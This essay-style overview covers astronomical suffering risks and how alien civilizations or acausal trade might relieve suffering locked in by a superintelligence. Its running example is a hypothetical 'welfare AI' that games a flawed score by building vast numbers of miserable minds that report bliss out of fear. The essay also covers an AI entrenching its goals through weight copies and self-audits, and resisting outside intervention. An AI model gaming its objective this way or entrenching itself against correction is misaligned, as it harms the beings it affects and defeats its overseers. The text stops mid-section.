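# Outside rescue from locked-in suffering: other civilizations and acausal trade

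## What locked-in suffering is, and how outsiders might reach it

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. Locked-in suffering is suffering maintained by a power that nobody in its territory can stop, replace or leave. Outside rescue means that agents who are not under that power end or reduce the suffering. The rescuer might be a civilization that arrives by spaceship, or a distant superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field) that trades for better treatment. Most of the work on the subject is in essays, forum posts and a few papers. Nobody has observed an alien civilization or a case of locked-in suffering on this scale, so the arguments rest on physics, game theory and thought experiments.

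### S-risks and their kinds

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave "s-risk" its usual definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). S-risks are risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", measured against the future suffering that someone's actions could affect. They distinguish s-risks from extinction risks and from the wider class of existential risks. In their example, an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. This counts as an s-risk even though there is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones and humanity loses hardly any of its potential.

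Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sets the threshold for an s-risk at several orders of magnitude above current suffering. Factory farming does not qualify, although DiGiovanni estimates in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that meat producers were killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020.

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product of something else an agent wants. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a civilization that has trillions of artificial minds do its computing under terrible conditions because that is efficient. An agential s-risk requires someone who intends harm, such as a dictator with the technology to punish enemies forever. A natural s-risk, such as wild animals suffering on very many planets, has no powerful agent behind it. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks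 because no one has yet seen signs of life beyond Earth.

Outside rescue matters most where a ruler resists it. The standard case is a distorted-goal AI, a superintelligence whose goal partly resembles human welfare but includes a proxy or an error that makes the outcome bad. DiGiovanni, following Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, describes one that cares about minds in general but has a flawed conception of happiness, and so fills its territory with minds that suffer. Suppose that designers told an AI, here called the welfare AI, to maximise human welfare, and scored it by multiplying the number of living human minds by how satisfied they report being. In tests the score tracked welfare well. Once the welfare AI controls the resources of many stars, it finds that the mind that takes the fewest resources to build and still gives a perfect report is one in constant misery that reports bliss out of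 fear. It builds 10²⁵ of these minds.

DiGiovanni lists such cases as agential because the AI deliberately brings about these states. Baumann's test is whether anyone wants the harm, and by that test the welfare AI looks more like an incidental case, because it would run contented minds just as readily if they scored as high and needed no more resources. The difference matters more than the label to anyone who hopes to bargain with the AI. Suppose a contented mind with a perfect report takes 3 per cent more computation. The welfare AI then loses about 3 per cent of its score by treating minds decently, and an outsider only has to make up that loss. But if the score counts the misery itself as happiness, the AI loses everything a mind contributed when it relieves that mind.

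### How a goal could stay fixed for billions of years

Writers use "lock-in" in a strict and a loose sense. The overview *What is lock in* includes a strict definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, which uses Bostrom's term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If an AI is the singleton and its values do not change, those values are locked in. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel later wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, defines the term more loosely. A feature of the world is locked in at some moment if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before and is much less uncertain afterwards.

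In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers the looser definition. He argues that defining lock-in as an inescapable state leaves out rulers who could change course at any time but never will. An outsider would most like to find rulers of this kind. The minds inside can do nothing about the welfare AI, but the AI could still treat them differently, and an outsider too weak to overthrow it might be able to give it a reason to.

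MacAskill restates Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's method for holding the goal in place roughly as follows. Somebody builds an AI to enforce a written constitution and gives it control of the police and the army. The AI stores copies of its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places so that no single accident destroys them all. It periodically reloads the original version to check whether its successors still have the original aim. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

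The welfare AI's scoring rule serves the same purpose as a constitution, so the AI doesn't need one. The AI also has its own reason to protect the rule. As DiGiovanni notes, an agent judges plans by its current goals, so it will tend to make sure its later versions share them.

The usual causes of change would also disappear. Digital rulers do not age. At technological maturity, when a society has discovered nearly everything it can, no new invention upsets the balance of power, and better forecasting prevents most blunders. The ruler does not need all these advantages at the start. A government secure for 10 years could use that time to become secure for another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

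Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, is less sure that goals survive. Writing about human goals, he thought it far from guaranteed that anyone could keep them stable through major self-modifications. He also reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that an AI which expects alien competitors might rush to build stronger successors without being able to verify their goals. An audit by the original version would partly address this risk, provided the original can still understand what it is auditing. Even if goals do drift, that is little comfort to the victims, because drift could make their treatment better or worse and they would have no control over it.

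Each of the ordinary ways out fails for its own reason:

- **Revolt.** The AI controls every armed machine. It also designs the population, and MacAskill points out that a ruler who designs his subjects need not even watch them, if he knows for certain that they will never rebel.
- **Persuasion.** An argument moves an agent only if it engages something the agent cares about. Tomasik's comparison is with brilliant people who know perfectly well what farm animals go through and eat meat anyway. The welfare AI may understand exactly what its minds feel and give it no weight, because the score gives it none.
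- **Exit.** A digital mind runs on its ruler's hardware and has no body to carry off. Even a mind that got out would need somewhere to go that the AI does not hold.
- **Death.** The ruler does not die, and the victims may not be able to either. Each living mind adds to the score, so when one fails the AI has every reason to restart it from a stored copy.

These limits all apply to insiders. Writers make more cautious claims about outsiders. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind in the 1950s and staffs the state with copies of himself, and says that such a regime could persist indefinitely "absent external interference". He names two things that could keep outsiders away: one group's dominance over everybody else, and defence-dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory is much easier than conquering it. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*,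 doubts that the first would last. Even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilization would meet "grabby aliens", civilizations that expand and take what they reach, in roughly a billion years. He concludes that "forever" is not at issue. That follows only if the aliens can break in, and they may not be able to if star systems are easy to defend.

### Where the outsiders are, and what they could do

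A would-be rescuer's options depend first on where it is. A civilization's reachable universe is the region it could ever reach by leaving now at near light speed, given cosmic expansion. If the welfare AI is inside that region, the civilization can send ships, weapons or ambassadors. Beyond it, space expands too fast for any ship or signal to cross the gap, so a civilization that far away can never physically affect the victims, even though it shares a universe with them.

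Other outsiders, if they exist, are in separate quantum branches or universes, so their distance from us is undefined. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch, and the branches then evolve separately. There may be a branch in which the welfare AI's designers got the score right. Some cosmological theories also propose other universes with no connection to ours.

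The last kind of outsider is someone running a simulation that contains the AI. They have complete power over the AI and could switch it off. But they have let the suffering continue so far, so it isn't clear that they would want to help the victims.

Writers have proposed four ways outsiders in these positions might help. The familiar one is arrival. The second is acausal payment, in which the rescuer uses acausal trade, an exchange between agents who cannot communicate and who each act on a prediction of what the other does in return. In the third, a simulation-based offer, the outsiders promise to reward AIs that behave well inside simulations they cannot tell from reality. The outsiders hope that an unsimulated AI, unsure whether it is simulated, will behave well too. In the fourth, the outsiders run exact copies of the victims and give the copies good lives, without trying to change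 the AI's behavior. This puts each victim in a state of indexical uncertainty, meaning that it does not know which of several identical observers it is.

| Route | Who could take it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Outsiders with the AI inside their reachable universe | They come in time, can overpower the AI or bargain with it, and want to help |
| Acausal payment | Outsiders anywhere, including other branches | Each side can predict the other, and the payer has something the AI wants |
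| Simulation-based offer | Anyone able to imitate the AI's situation convincingly | The AI cannot rule out being simulated, and it values the reward |
| Copying the victims | Anyone able to reconstruct the victims' minds | A good continuation elsewhere counts as relief for the mind that suffers here |

The idea that outsiders might physically arrive has the longest history outside decision theory. David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for probes that would relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Tomasik objects that nobody has found any such animals, that alien life might be mostly bacteria and plants, and that environmentalists would want the habitats left alone. Pearce's missions have one advantage over a rescue from the welfare AI, because no one on those planets would be defending the suffering.

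The routes also differ in what they would achieve if they succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that the welfare AI would rule for 10 billion years if nobody interfered. A fleet that overthrows it after 5 billion years prevents the second half of the suffering. A bargain that makes a tenth of the minds comfortable from the first day reduces the suffering by a tenth but leaves the AI in charge. Prevention would stop the suffering before it starts. Suppose that distant civilizations have a policy of rewarding AIs that never build suffering minds, and that a young AI can work this out before it builds anything. If the prospect of reward persuades the AI, no one suffers. If it persuades one AI in fifty, the policy prevents 2 per cent of the suffering in expectation.

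Such a policy is weak because once the AI has behaved well, the distant civilization already has what it wanted and gains nothing further by rewarding the AI. An AI good enough to predict the policy will predict this too. Whether giving the reward is rational depends on the theory of rational choice that the civilization follows.

### A dilemma against a near copy

In this example, two AIs are in regions that can never exchange a signal. The second is a near copy of the first, with nearly the same code and information. Each cares only about its own goal, and each can spend 1 unit of its resources on something worth 5 units to the other. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first AI's payoff and the second is its copy's.

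| | Copy gives | Copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **First AI gives** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **First AI keeps** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by keeping, whatever the other does, and both do worse if both keep.

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act whose effects are best. The first AI's act has no effect on the copy, and keeping yields 1 more than giving whatever the copy does (5 rather than 4 if the copy gives, 0 rather than −1 if it keeps). So the first AI keeps, the copy reasons in the same way, and both end with nothing.

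An agent following evidential decision theory chooses the act with the best expected outcome, treating its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. If the copy does whatever the first AI does with probability *p*, giving is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1, and keeping is worth 5(1 − *p*). Giving is worth more when *p* is above 0.6. At *p* = 0.9, giving is worth 3.5 and keeping 0.5. At *p* = 0.55, giving is worth 1.75 and keeping 2.25, so the evidential agent keeps, as the causal agent does.

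The same condition holds for other stakes. An evidential agent gives when *D* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *D* is the amount by which giving raises the probability that the other side gives, *b* is the benefit received and *c* is the loss from giving. *D* may be close to 1 between near copies but tiny between humans and an alien species. Tomasik considers whether a human decision to stay out of space would make other civilizations likelier to do the same, and calls the point "probably pretty weak" for this reason. If *D* is one in a thousand, the benefit has to be more than a thousand times the loss.

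In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that an agent can in some sense control events it has no causal contact with. His main case is the dilemma above with *p* equal to 1: a deterministic AI that wants money only for itself has a perfect copy far away, and the copy always makes the same choice it does. Causal decision theorists reply that the AI's choice has no effect on the copy's. In their view, an agent that gives away resources for this reason is "managing the news", or creating evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. The two sides disagree about whether a correlation can be a reason to act when the act has no causal effect on the correlated event.

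A causal agent that foresaw such dilemmas would have a motive to rewrite itself into a giver. A commentary on Carlsmith's essay, *Can you control the past*, explains that this would not resolve the disagreement in practice, because the rewritten agent would cooperate only with those who made their predictions after the rewrite and would still defect against anyone who made them earlier. This rules out nearly all distant trade. No effect of the rewrite reaches a civilization outside causal contact, so a causal agent never has a reason to become the kind of agent that trades with one.

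An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in. In the dilemma as stated, it gives to a close enough copy, as an evidential agent does. The two can choose differently once the first AI learns more about its copy. Suppose it has analysed the copy so thoroughly that it knows the copy gives, and that the copy does so only because it predicts a gift in return. An evidential agent then compares 4 units for giving with 5 for keeping, and keeps, because its own choice no longer gives it evidence about the copy's. The copy could predict that too, and so would never have given. An updateless agent compares whole policies. Giving to a copy that gives because it predicts a gift in return yields 4, while keeping once it knows the copy gives yields 0, so it gives even when keeping would gain it one more unit. A distant party needs the AI to have this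 disposition if its promise to reward good behaviour is to be credible.

In a comment on Carlsmith, Vladimir Nesov adds that an agent's policy determines how its instances act and, in general, which instances exist. He therefore prefers to think of the agent as the algorithm that all the instances run. This applies to the welfare AI if other civilizations predict it by simulating it, because its policy then helps determine how many simulated versions of it exist.

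When the two AIs are in different branches, the calculation also needs each branch's measure. Measure is the weight given to a branch or region of a very large world when counting its contents. The usual weight for a quantum branch is its squared amplitude, which textbook quantum mechanics treats as a probability. There is no generally accepted rule for assigning weights in an infinite universe.

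Suppose that a quantum event decided which of the two AIs came to power, so that the first rules in some branches and the copy rules in the others, and neither has any resources where the other rules. The stakes are as before, the two AIs make the same choice, and each cares about all branches in proportion to their measure. If the first AI adopts a policy of giving, it gives up 1 unit in its own branches and gains 5 in the copy's. If both sets of branches have equal measure, giving is well worthwhile. If the copy's branches have only a tenth of the measure of its own, the first AI gains 0.5 for every 1 it gives up, so it keeps its resources. An evidential agent can accept this reasoning as long as it regards the other branches as real. If an ordinary coin toss with only one outcome had decided which AI ruled, an evidential ruler would expect no return from giving, and only an updateless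 one would still give.

We also have to assess a rescue by measure instead of by counting victims. If the world is infinite, it may contain infinitely many victims of AIs like this one both before and after any rescue, and outsiders can at most change the share of the total measure in which such victims suffer.

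## Rescue by a civilization that arrives

Tomasik also objects to David Pearce's "cosmic rescue missions" for wild animals on grounds of scale. Living things on a planet capture a tiny fraction of the energy their star gives off. A spacefaring civilization could capture far more of it and run far more minds, some of which would probably suffer. So he expects space colonization to add to total suffering even if every planet within reach held suffering animals and the colonists were committed to helping them.

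Stopping the welfare AI would relieve far more suffering than a mission to wild animals could, because the AI already uses the output of many stars to run miserable minds. The rescuers also wouldn't have to build any new minds. But the AI would fight back. Rescue by arrival requires that another civilization exists within reach, arrives in time, can defeat the AI or at least bargain with it, and cares about the victims.

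### Neighbours within reach

Many people expect a universe this large to contain other civilizations, yet nobody has seen a trace of one, a conflict known as the Fermi paradox. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) traces the paradox to how people estimate the number of civilizations. They usually multiply single best guesses for quantities such as the share of planets on which life begins, though nobody knows that share to within many orders of magnitude. Suppose we think it equally likely that life begins on one planet in a thousand and on one in 10³⁰. The average of the two rates predicts a universe full of life, but there is still an even chance that the lower rate is right and we are alone. Using realistic ranges instead of single guesses, the paper finds a substantial probability that the observable universe holds no other intelligent life, so it is unsurprising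 that we have seen none.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) builds on their calculation and gives a 42 per cent chance that other communicating civilizations exist in the observable universe. Its baseline sets the expected number of civilizations at one, because we know of one. If civilizations arise independently, the chance of at least two is then 26.4 per cent and the chance of at least one is 63.2 per cent. Given that at least one exists, the chance of others is the first figure divided by the second, or 42 per cent. This result depends almost entirely on the starting number. With an expected number of 0.01, the same formula gives half a per cent. Any others may also be too far away to help, since the observable universe is much larger than the reachable universe.

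*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from a different puzzle, which is why humans appeared so early. Hanson and colleagues assume that life must complete several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps rises as the *n*th power of the time available, so with six steps a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. Most advanced life should therefore appear long after today, unless something prevents it. Hanson and colleagues propose that grabby civilizations prevent it by filling the universe, so a civilization that finds empty space around it must have arisen early.

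Their model has three parameters. They estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, with six as a middle estimate. They set the birth rate of grabby civilizations by assuming that our own date is typical for one to begin. They infer that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light because we see no alien territory. A slow expander would cover a large part of our sky long before it reached us, while a fast one would arrive soon after its light. On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

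*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that there may have been no hard steps. It suggests that early Earth may have been unfit for complex cells and animals, and that each became possible once the environment had changed enough. Humans then evolved fairly quickly, neither early nor late. If that is right, the puzzle that Hanson and colleagues used grabby aliens to solve disappears. But intelligent life would also be less rare than the hard-steps model predicts, so this argument gives no reason to expect fewer neighbouring civilizations.

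*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) uses a model without hard steps. Its only inputs are the rate at which galaxies launch self-spreading machines, the machines' speed and the earliest launch date. The share of galaxies filled by the machines is 1 − e^(−*X*), where *X* is the average number of launches that have had time to reach a given galaxy. *X* grows with the cube of the speed because the machines spread as a sphere. If launches could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies would fill half the universe by today at a tenth of light speed. Near light speed, one per billion galaxies would be enough. The model can't show whether anyone has launched such machines, but it implies that launches must be extraordinarily rare if most of the universe is still empty.

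The chance of such a rescue depends partly on what we can infer from our own existence. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a hypothesis gains weight in proportion to the number of observers in our position that it predicts. Suppose we start with even odds between a universe where a civilization like ours arises in one galaxy per million and a universe where it arises in one per hundred million. The first has a hundred times as many observers like us, so SIA makes it a hundred times as likely as the second. The main rival, the self-sampling assumption, treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) explains that this assumption favours conditions in which we are typical, regardless of how often civilizations like ours occur.

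In 2019 Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, combined the self-indication assumption (SIA) with the observation that no aliens have reached our galaxy. SIA gives more weight to universes with many civilizations, and the observation rules out the most crowded ones, which leaves a fairly narrow range for how common civilizations are. He then simulated civilizations spreading at 80 per cent of light speed. On average, other civilizations would have colonized 95 per cent of the reachable universe before ships from Earth arrived. If we stayed at home, others would eventually colonize about two-thirds of the remaining 5 per cent.

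Finnveden borrowed most of his assumptions about the origin of life from Sandberg and colleagues, so the disagreement between them comes mainly from SIA. He doesn't accept SIA as a rule for belief. He prefers a theory on which an agent should give more weight to universes that contain more copies of itself, because its choice settles what all the copies do. That theory leads to the same decisions as SIA, but it makes the 95 per cent a guide to action rather than a forecast of whether help will come.

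Kipping also applies SIA to his own model. The number of observers like us is proportional to the launch rate λ multiplied by the share of space still empty, or λe^(−*k*λ), where *k* is a constant. This number has a broad peak at *k*λ = 1, when the universe is 63 per cent full. If every order of magnitude of λ starts out equally likely, weighting by the number of observers makes every filled share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. So even for someone who accepts SIA, this model gives only a reason to expect that some expanding civilizations exist, and little idea of how much space they have taken.

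One can also argue for a crowded universe without SIA. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* points out that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption. Informed people still disagree widely, as an exchange quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* shows. MacAskill says that one could reasonably put a 90 per cent probability on aliens settling the star systems we would otherwise settle. Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, replies that he thinks it more likely that we are alone in the region we can affect.

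Astronomical searches have ruled out only some kinds of neighbouring civilization. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), the G-HAT survey looked for galaxies whose civilizations turn much of the starlight into waste heat, and found no obvious case. Machines that spread without emitting that much heat could have escaped notice. Hanson and colleagues concede that if alien territory looks only subtly different from the rest of the sky, they cannot infer a high expansion speed. In that case, a rescuer might be nearer than their model suggests but expanding more slowly.

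If Finnveden's figure is roughly right, other civilizations would reduce the welfare AI's harm even without trying to help. An AI from Earth would find most of the reachable universe taken and could occupy only about a twentieth of it. That would prevent far more suffering than most rescues could, provided the other civilizations don't fill their own territory with suffering.

### When help would arrive

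*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, estimates that civilizations spanning many galaxies would be on the order of a billion light years away. The table assumes that the nearest rescuer is exactly a billion light years from the welfare AI, that the suffering continues at a constant rate, and that the rescuer ends all of it on arrival. It ignores the expansion of space, which would make each journey somewhat longer.

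| Rescuer's journey | Time until arrival | Suffering averted if it would last 2 billion years | Suffering averted if it would last a trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves when the suffering starts, at light speed | 1 billion years | 50% | 99.9% |
| Leaves when it starts, at 80% of light speed | 1.25 billion years | 37.5% | 99.9% |
| Leaves when it starts, at half light speed | 2 billion years | 0% | 99.8% |
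| Leaves on seeing it, at 80% of light speed | 2.25 billion years | 0% | 99.8% |

The last row applies to a rescuer that sets out only after seeing what is happening, because the light carrying the news takes a billion years to arrive. A call for help would be no faster. Turchin (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, lists such calls among the ways aliens might reduce catastrophic risks. People could send one only before the lock-in, because the victims have no transmitter. Anyone hostile could also hear it.

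A rescuer that is already expanding doesn't need to hear about the AI first, because its frontier will run into the AI's anyway. In one scenario, with expansion at half light speed and six hard steps, Hanson and colleagues find that half of all grabby civilizations first meet another between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years after they begin. At three-quarters of light speed and with twelve steps, the range is 0.2 to 0.9 billion years. These figures cover only the time until two frontiers touch. If both sides expand at the same speed, they meet halfway. Even if the rescuer could then cross the border unopposed, it would need at least as long again to reach the place where the AI began, so the victims there, who may have suffered longest, would get help last.

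A rescuer's delay hardly matters in the trillion-year column, and suffering could physically last that long, since Hanson and colleagues estimate that the longest-lived stars last about 20 trillion years. But the column assumes a constant rate of suffering, and an AI that wants as many minds as possible may have no reason to spread them out over time. If the welfare AI uses nine-tenths of its energy in the first billion years, a rescuer who arrives after that can avert at most a tenth of the suffering, even if the last minds would have run for a trillion years.

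Rescuers also have limited time to set out. According to Finnveden, after about 100 billion years cosmic expansion will confine every traveller to its own group of galaxies. Our group has a little over 50 galaxies. The volume a civilization can reach shrinks long before then: one that arises 10 billion years from now could reach only 15 per cent of the volume that we could. If the suffering would last a trillion years, rescuers from outside the group would have to set out in the first tenth of that time.

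### Attack and defence between the stars

*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* acknowledges that hardly any strategic analysis exists of what would happen after another civilization arrived, then attempts some. The paper is a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, who had argued that settling space would lead to endless wars, and it argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. An attacker has to bring its forces across interstellar distances, with long delays and no supplies on the way, while a defender knows the territory, has its industry nearby and can concentrate its forces where the attacker appears. The one exception the paper allows is a huge gap in technology, which it considers possible between our descendants and aliens.

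It adds two reasons why war would not be worthwhile. Defenders who were losing could destroy most of what the attacker came for, and the attacker could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. Neither reason deters a rescuer. The rescuer could not find these victims at another star, and if a losing AI destroyed the minds it held, that would end the suffering the rescuer came to stop, although nobody would be left to live a better life. The argument from distance still applies to both rescuers and plunderers.

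If rescuers arrive after a billion years, both they and the AI have probably reached technological maturity, so neither side has better weapons. The AI is weakest when it is young, but the rescuers are still on their way then.

Turchin notes that a wave of probes travelling at almost the speed of light would give no visible warning. Slower probes would give a defender time to prepare. A defender who sees a fleet leave from a billion light years away has about 110 million years if the fleet travels at 90 per cent of light speed, and about a million years at 99.9 per cent. Turchin also observes that an expanded civilization will have used up the resources an invader would need to build more probes, and he cites a study by Korhonen that found interstellar war unlikely.

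The rescuer might release machines that hunt the AI's machines. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested something like this in 1983 to explain why self-replicating probes have not overrun the galaxy. Kipping reports that when Forgan modelled the idea in 2019, the hunters did not generally reduce the number of probes by much. Destroying the AI's territory looks no easier. The reply to Torres estimates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns into energy. The work would last tens or hundreds of millions of years, and the enemy could respond throughout.

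An attack by radio would take fewer resources. Turchin describes a message that tempts its recipients into running a program that is actually a hostile AI. By his account, this works only on a civilization that has computers but no advanced AI of its own, so it would not work against the welfare AI.

The claim that defenders have the advantage rests on untested arguments about supply lines and a few untested models. If it holds, a rescuer can stop the welfare AI from expanding but cannot free the minds it already has. MacAskill's concern that defence-dominance might keep outsiders away from a locked-in regime would then be justified.

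### A settlement at the border

Two civilizations that cannot conquer each other may still trade. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether grabby civilizations that meet will fight or keep peaceful borders. Tomasik expects any two civilizations to gain from trade if each values additional control less the more it already has. The welfare AI doesn't meet that condition, because its ten-billionth mind adds as much to its score as the first. It can still trade, because it aims for as many minds as possible with perfect reports, while the rescuer aims to keep the minds from suffering. In Finnveden's example of such a deal, a civilization that experiments on minds agrees to use some future equivalent of anaesthesia in return for compensation.

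Suppose the two sides dispute 100 galaxies along their border. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning them all, and the war destroys 20. On average, each side would get 40 galaxies from a war, compared with 50 from an equal split. The rescuer offers to take 45 and leave the AI 55 if the AI treats some of its minds decently. If contented minds take 3 per cent more computation, as in the earlier example, the AI's 5 extra galaxies provide the extra computation needed for decent treatment across roughly 170 galaxies. Both sides do better than they would by fighting.

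A concession of that size would be negligible in a large territory. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, grabby civilizations end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies each. To make up for the AI's losses across 10 million galaxies, the rescuer would have to hand over about 300,000, or 3 per cent of its own territory if it also has 10 million. The AI might demand more than that.

The rescuer may also be able to help by sharing knowledge. Tomasik thinks that better understanding alone could bring some improvements, without either side giving anything up. If the rescuer knew how to build a contented mind that gives a perfect report and takes no extra computation, it could share the design, and the AI would have no reason to refuse. But an AI that has studied minds for a billion years has probably already found any such design.

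Both sides would also need some way to enforce the agreement. Ships at the border can detect a massing fleet, but not what a mind feels in a computer millions of light years inside the AI's territory. The rescuer would need inspectors there, or hardware it had designed itself. The AI might refuse both, because an inspector who can check all its computers is also well placed to sabotage them. Still, two civilizations at a border can talk, inspect and retaliate, unlike partners in an acausal trade.

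### How common compassion is

A civilization would have to care a good deal about strangers to give up 3 per cent of its territory to help them. Tomasik suspects that humans are more empathetic than the average civilization, partly because we seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth. He attributes this partly to parental care and trade, but admits that some of these causes would exist in any species that develops advanced technology. His other reason is that we will usually agree more with our own society's morals than with a random society's, because we grew up with them.

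The second reason would lead any civilization to rank itself above average, so it is no evidence that aliens care less about suffering. The first is evidence, but it compares us with animals that never built a civilization. In a later essay, which *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes, Tomasik imagines other species in our place. Bonobos might have been more compassionate than we are, and chimpanzees or killer whales much less. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that a species has to cooperate to colonize space, so those that manage it should be fairly peaceful. Tomasik answers that an authoritarian government, or strong loyalty to one's own group, could produce the cooperation without any kindness to outsiders.

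The same post quotes DiGiovanni, who lists evidence against human exceptionalism: the growth of factory farming, the genocides of the last two centuries, and a degree of planned aggression unique among primates. He stresses that we have a sample of one. Concern for all beings alike might follow from cooperation and rational reflection, in which case many civilizations would share it, or it might be an accident of particular human cultures. The post suggests treating humans as typical until somebody shows otherwise. That default is reasonable but discouraging, because humans have never given up 3 per cent of their resources for the animals they farm, whose suffering is nearby and well documented.

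The reply to Torres is more hopeful. It traces aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin to natural selection, and predicts that digital civilizations will lose them. But if Tomasik is right about parental care, much of our compassion also comes from natural selection, and a digital civilization might lose that too.

The arrivals may not share their makers' values. Turchin thinks alien civilizations will most likely reach us in the form of AI. Even kind aliens would have lost control of their expansion if they had made the same kind of mistake as the welfare AI's designers. Two AIs with distorted goals could meet and disagree only about where the border between them should be.

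But not every neighbour has to care. If the AI's territory borders on ten civilizations and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of caring enough to commit resources to a rescue, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. If only one does, it would have to supply all the resources itself or settle for helping the minds nearest to it. It might also believe that it should leave other civilizations alone.

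### Arrivals that make matters worse

A rescuer can at most end the suffering, but a bad encounter could multiply it. Suppose an arrival has a 10 per cent chance of ending the suffering and a 2.5 per cent chance of making it five times as great. The expected reduction then equals the expected increase, even though success is four times as likely as disaster.

Preparations for war could increase suffering. Tomasik suggests that rival AIs, even if they never fought, might simulate very many possible battles to find out how each would end, in enough detail that the simulated combatants suffer. He also warns that arrivals descended from humans could do more harm than aliens, because we tend to simulate things like ourselves, which are more likely to be able to suffer. A victory by the arriving civilization might not help the victims either. The reply to Torres is optimistic about space, but it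 says that nothing guarantees aliens would be less efficient than humans at inflicting suffering.

A conqueror who cares nothing for the victims might still end their suffering by accident. DiGiovanni notes, as weak evidence, that beings with values unrelated to ours would tend to create less of both what we consider good and what we consider bad. If such a civilization defeated the welfare AI and used its stars to run computers without minds, the suffering would stop as completely as after a deliberate rescue, though the victims would be dead. Tomasik doubts that an indifferent conqueror would be so harmless, because even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would do science, experiment on sentient creatures and need intelligent robots to run its factories, and the robots might suffer too.

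## Paying an AI that can never be contacted

If the welfare AI is beyond the rescuer's reachable universe or in another quantum branch, the two can't enforce a deal through inspections and retaliation, as they could at a border. Some writers think the two could still make a deal through acausal trade.

### How a trade without contact works

Consider a superintelligence in another branch, here called the benefactor, whose human makers got its goal right. It wants less suffering everywhere, including in places it can never see. Because contented minds take 3 per cent more computation, treating all of its 10²⁵ minds decently would leave the welfare AI with room for about 3 × 10²³ fewer. The trade would go like this:

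1. The benefactor works out what kinds of AI probably exist elsewhere. It knows how its own makers nearly failed, and concludes that some branches contain an AI with the welfare AI's scoring rule.
2. It works out what such an AI would accept as payment, which is more human minds with perfect reports, wherever they are.
3. It settles on a policy. If the AI treats its minds decently, the benefactor will build 6 × 10²³ contented human minds that it would not otherwise have built. If the AI doesn't, the benefactor will build none of them.
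4. The welfare AI asks who else exists and what they want from it, and works out the benefactor's policy.
5. The AI compares its options. Decent treatment loses it 3 × 10²³ minds at home and gains it 6 × 10²³ elsewhere, so it treats its minds decently.
6. The benefactor predicts the AI's choice and builds the minds.

Neither side sees whether the other has kept the bargain. The AI behaves well because the payment depends on a prediction of its behaviour, and the benefactor pays because the AI's behaviour depends on a prediction of the payment. The predictions don't have to be perfect. By the rule from the earlier dilemma, *D* × *b* > *c*, the AI accepts if decent treatment raises the probability of payment by more than 0.5.

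*Acausal normalcy*, an essay on agreements of this kind, suggests that the parties could write out arguments or formal proofs about each other, which takes much less computation than a simulation. Neither side would then have to simulate the other simulating it, and so on without end. The benefactor has another reason to prefer proofs, since a detailed simulation of the AI's territory might itself contain suffering minds.

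### Five conditions, and how the welfare AI meets them

The trade works only if both parties follow a suitable decision theory, have goals that extend to distant regions, can model each other accurately, stand to gain, and can settle on terms without talking.

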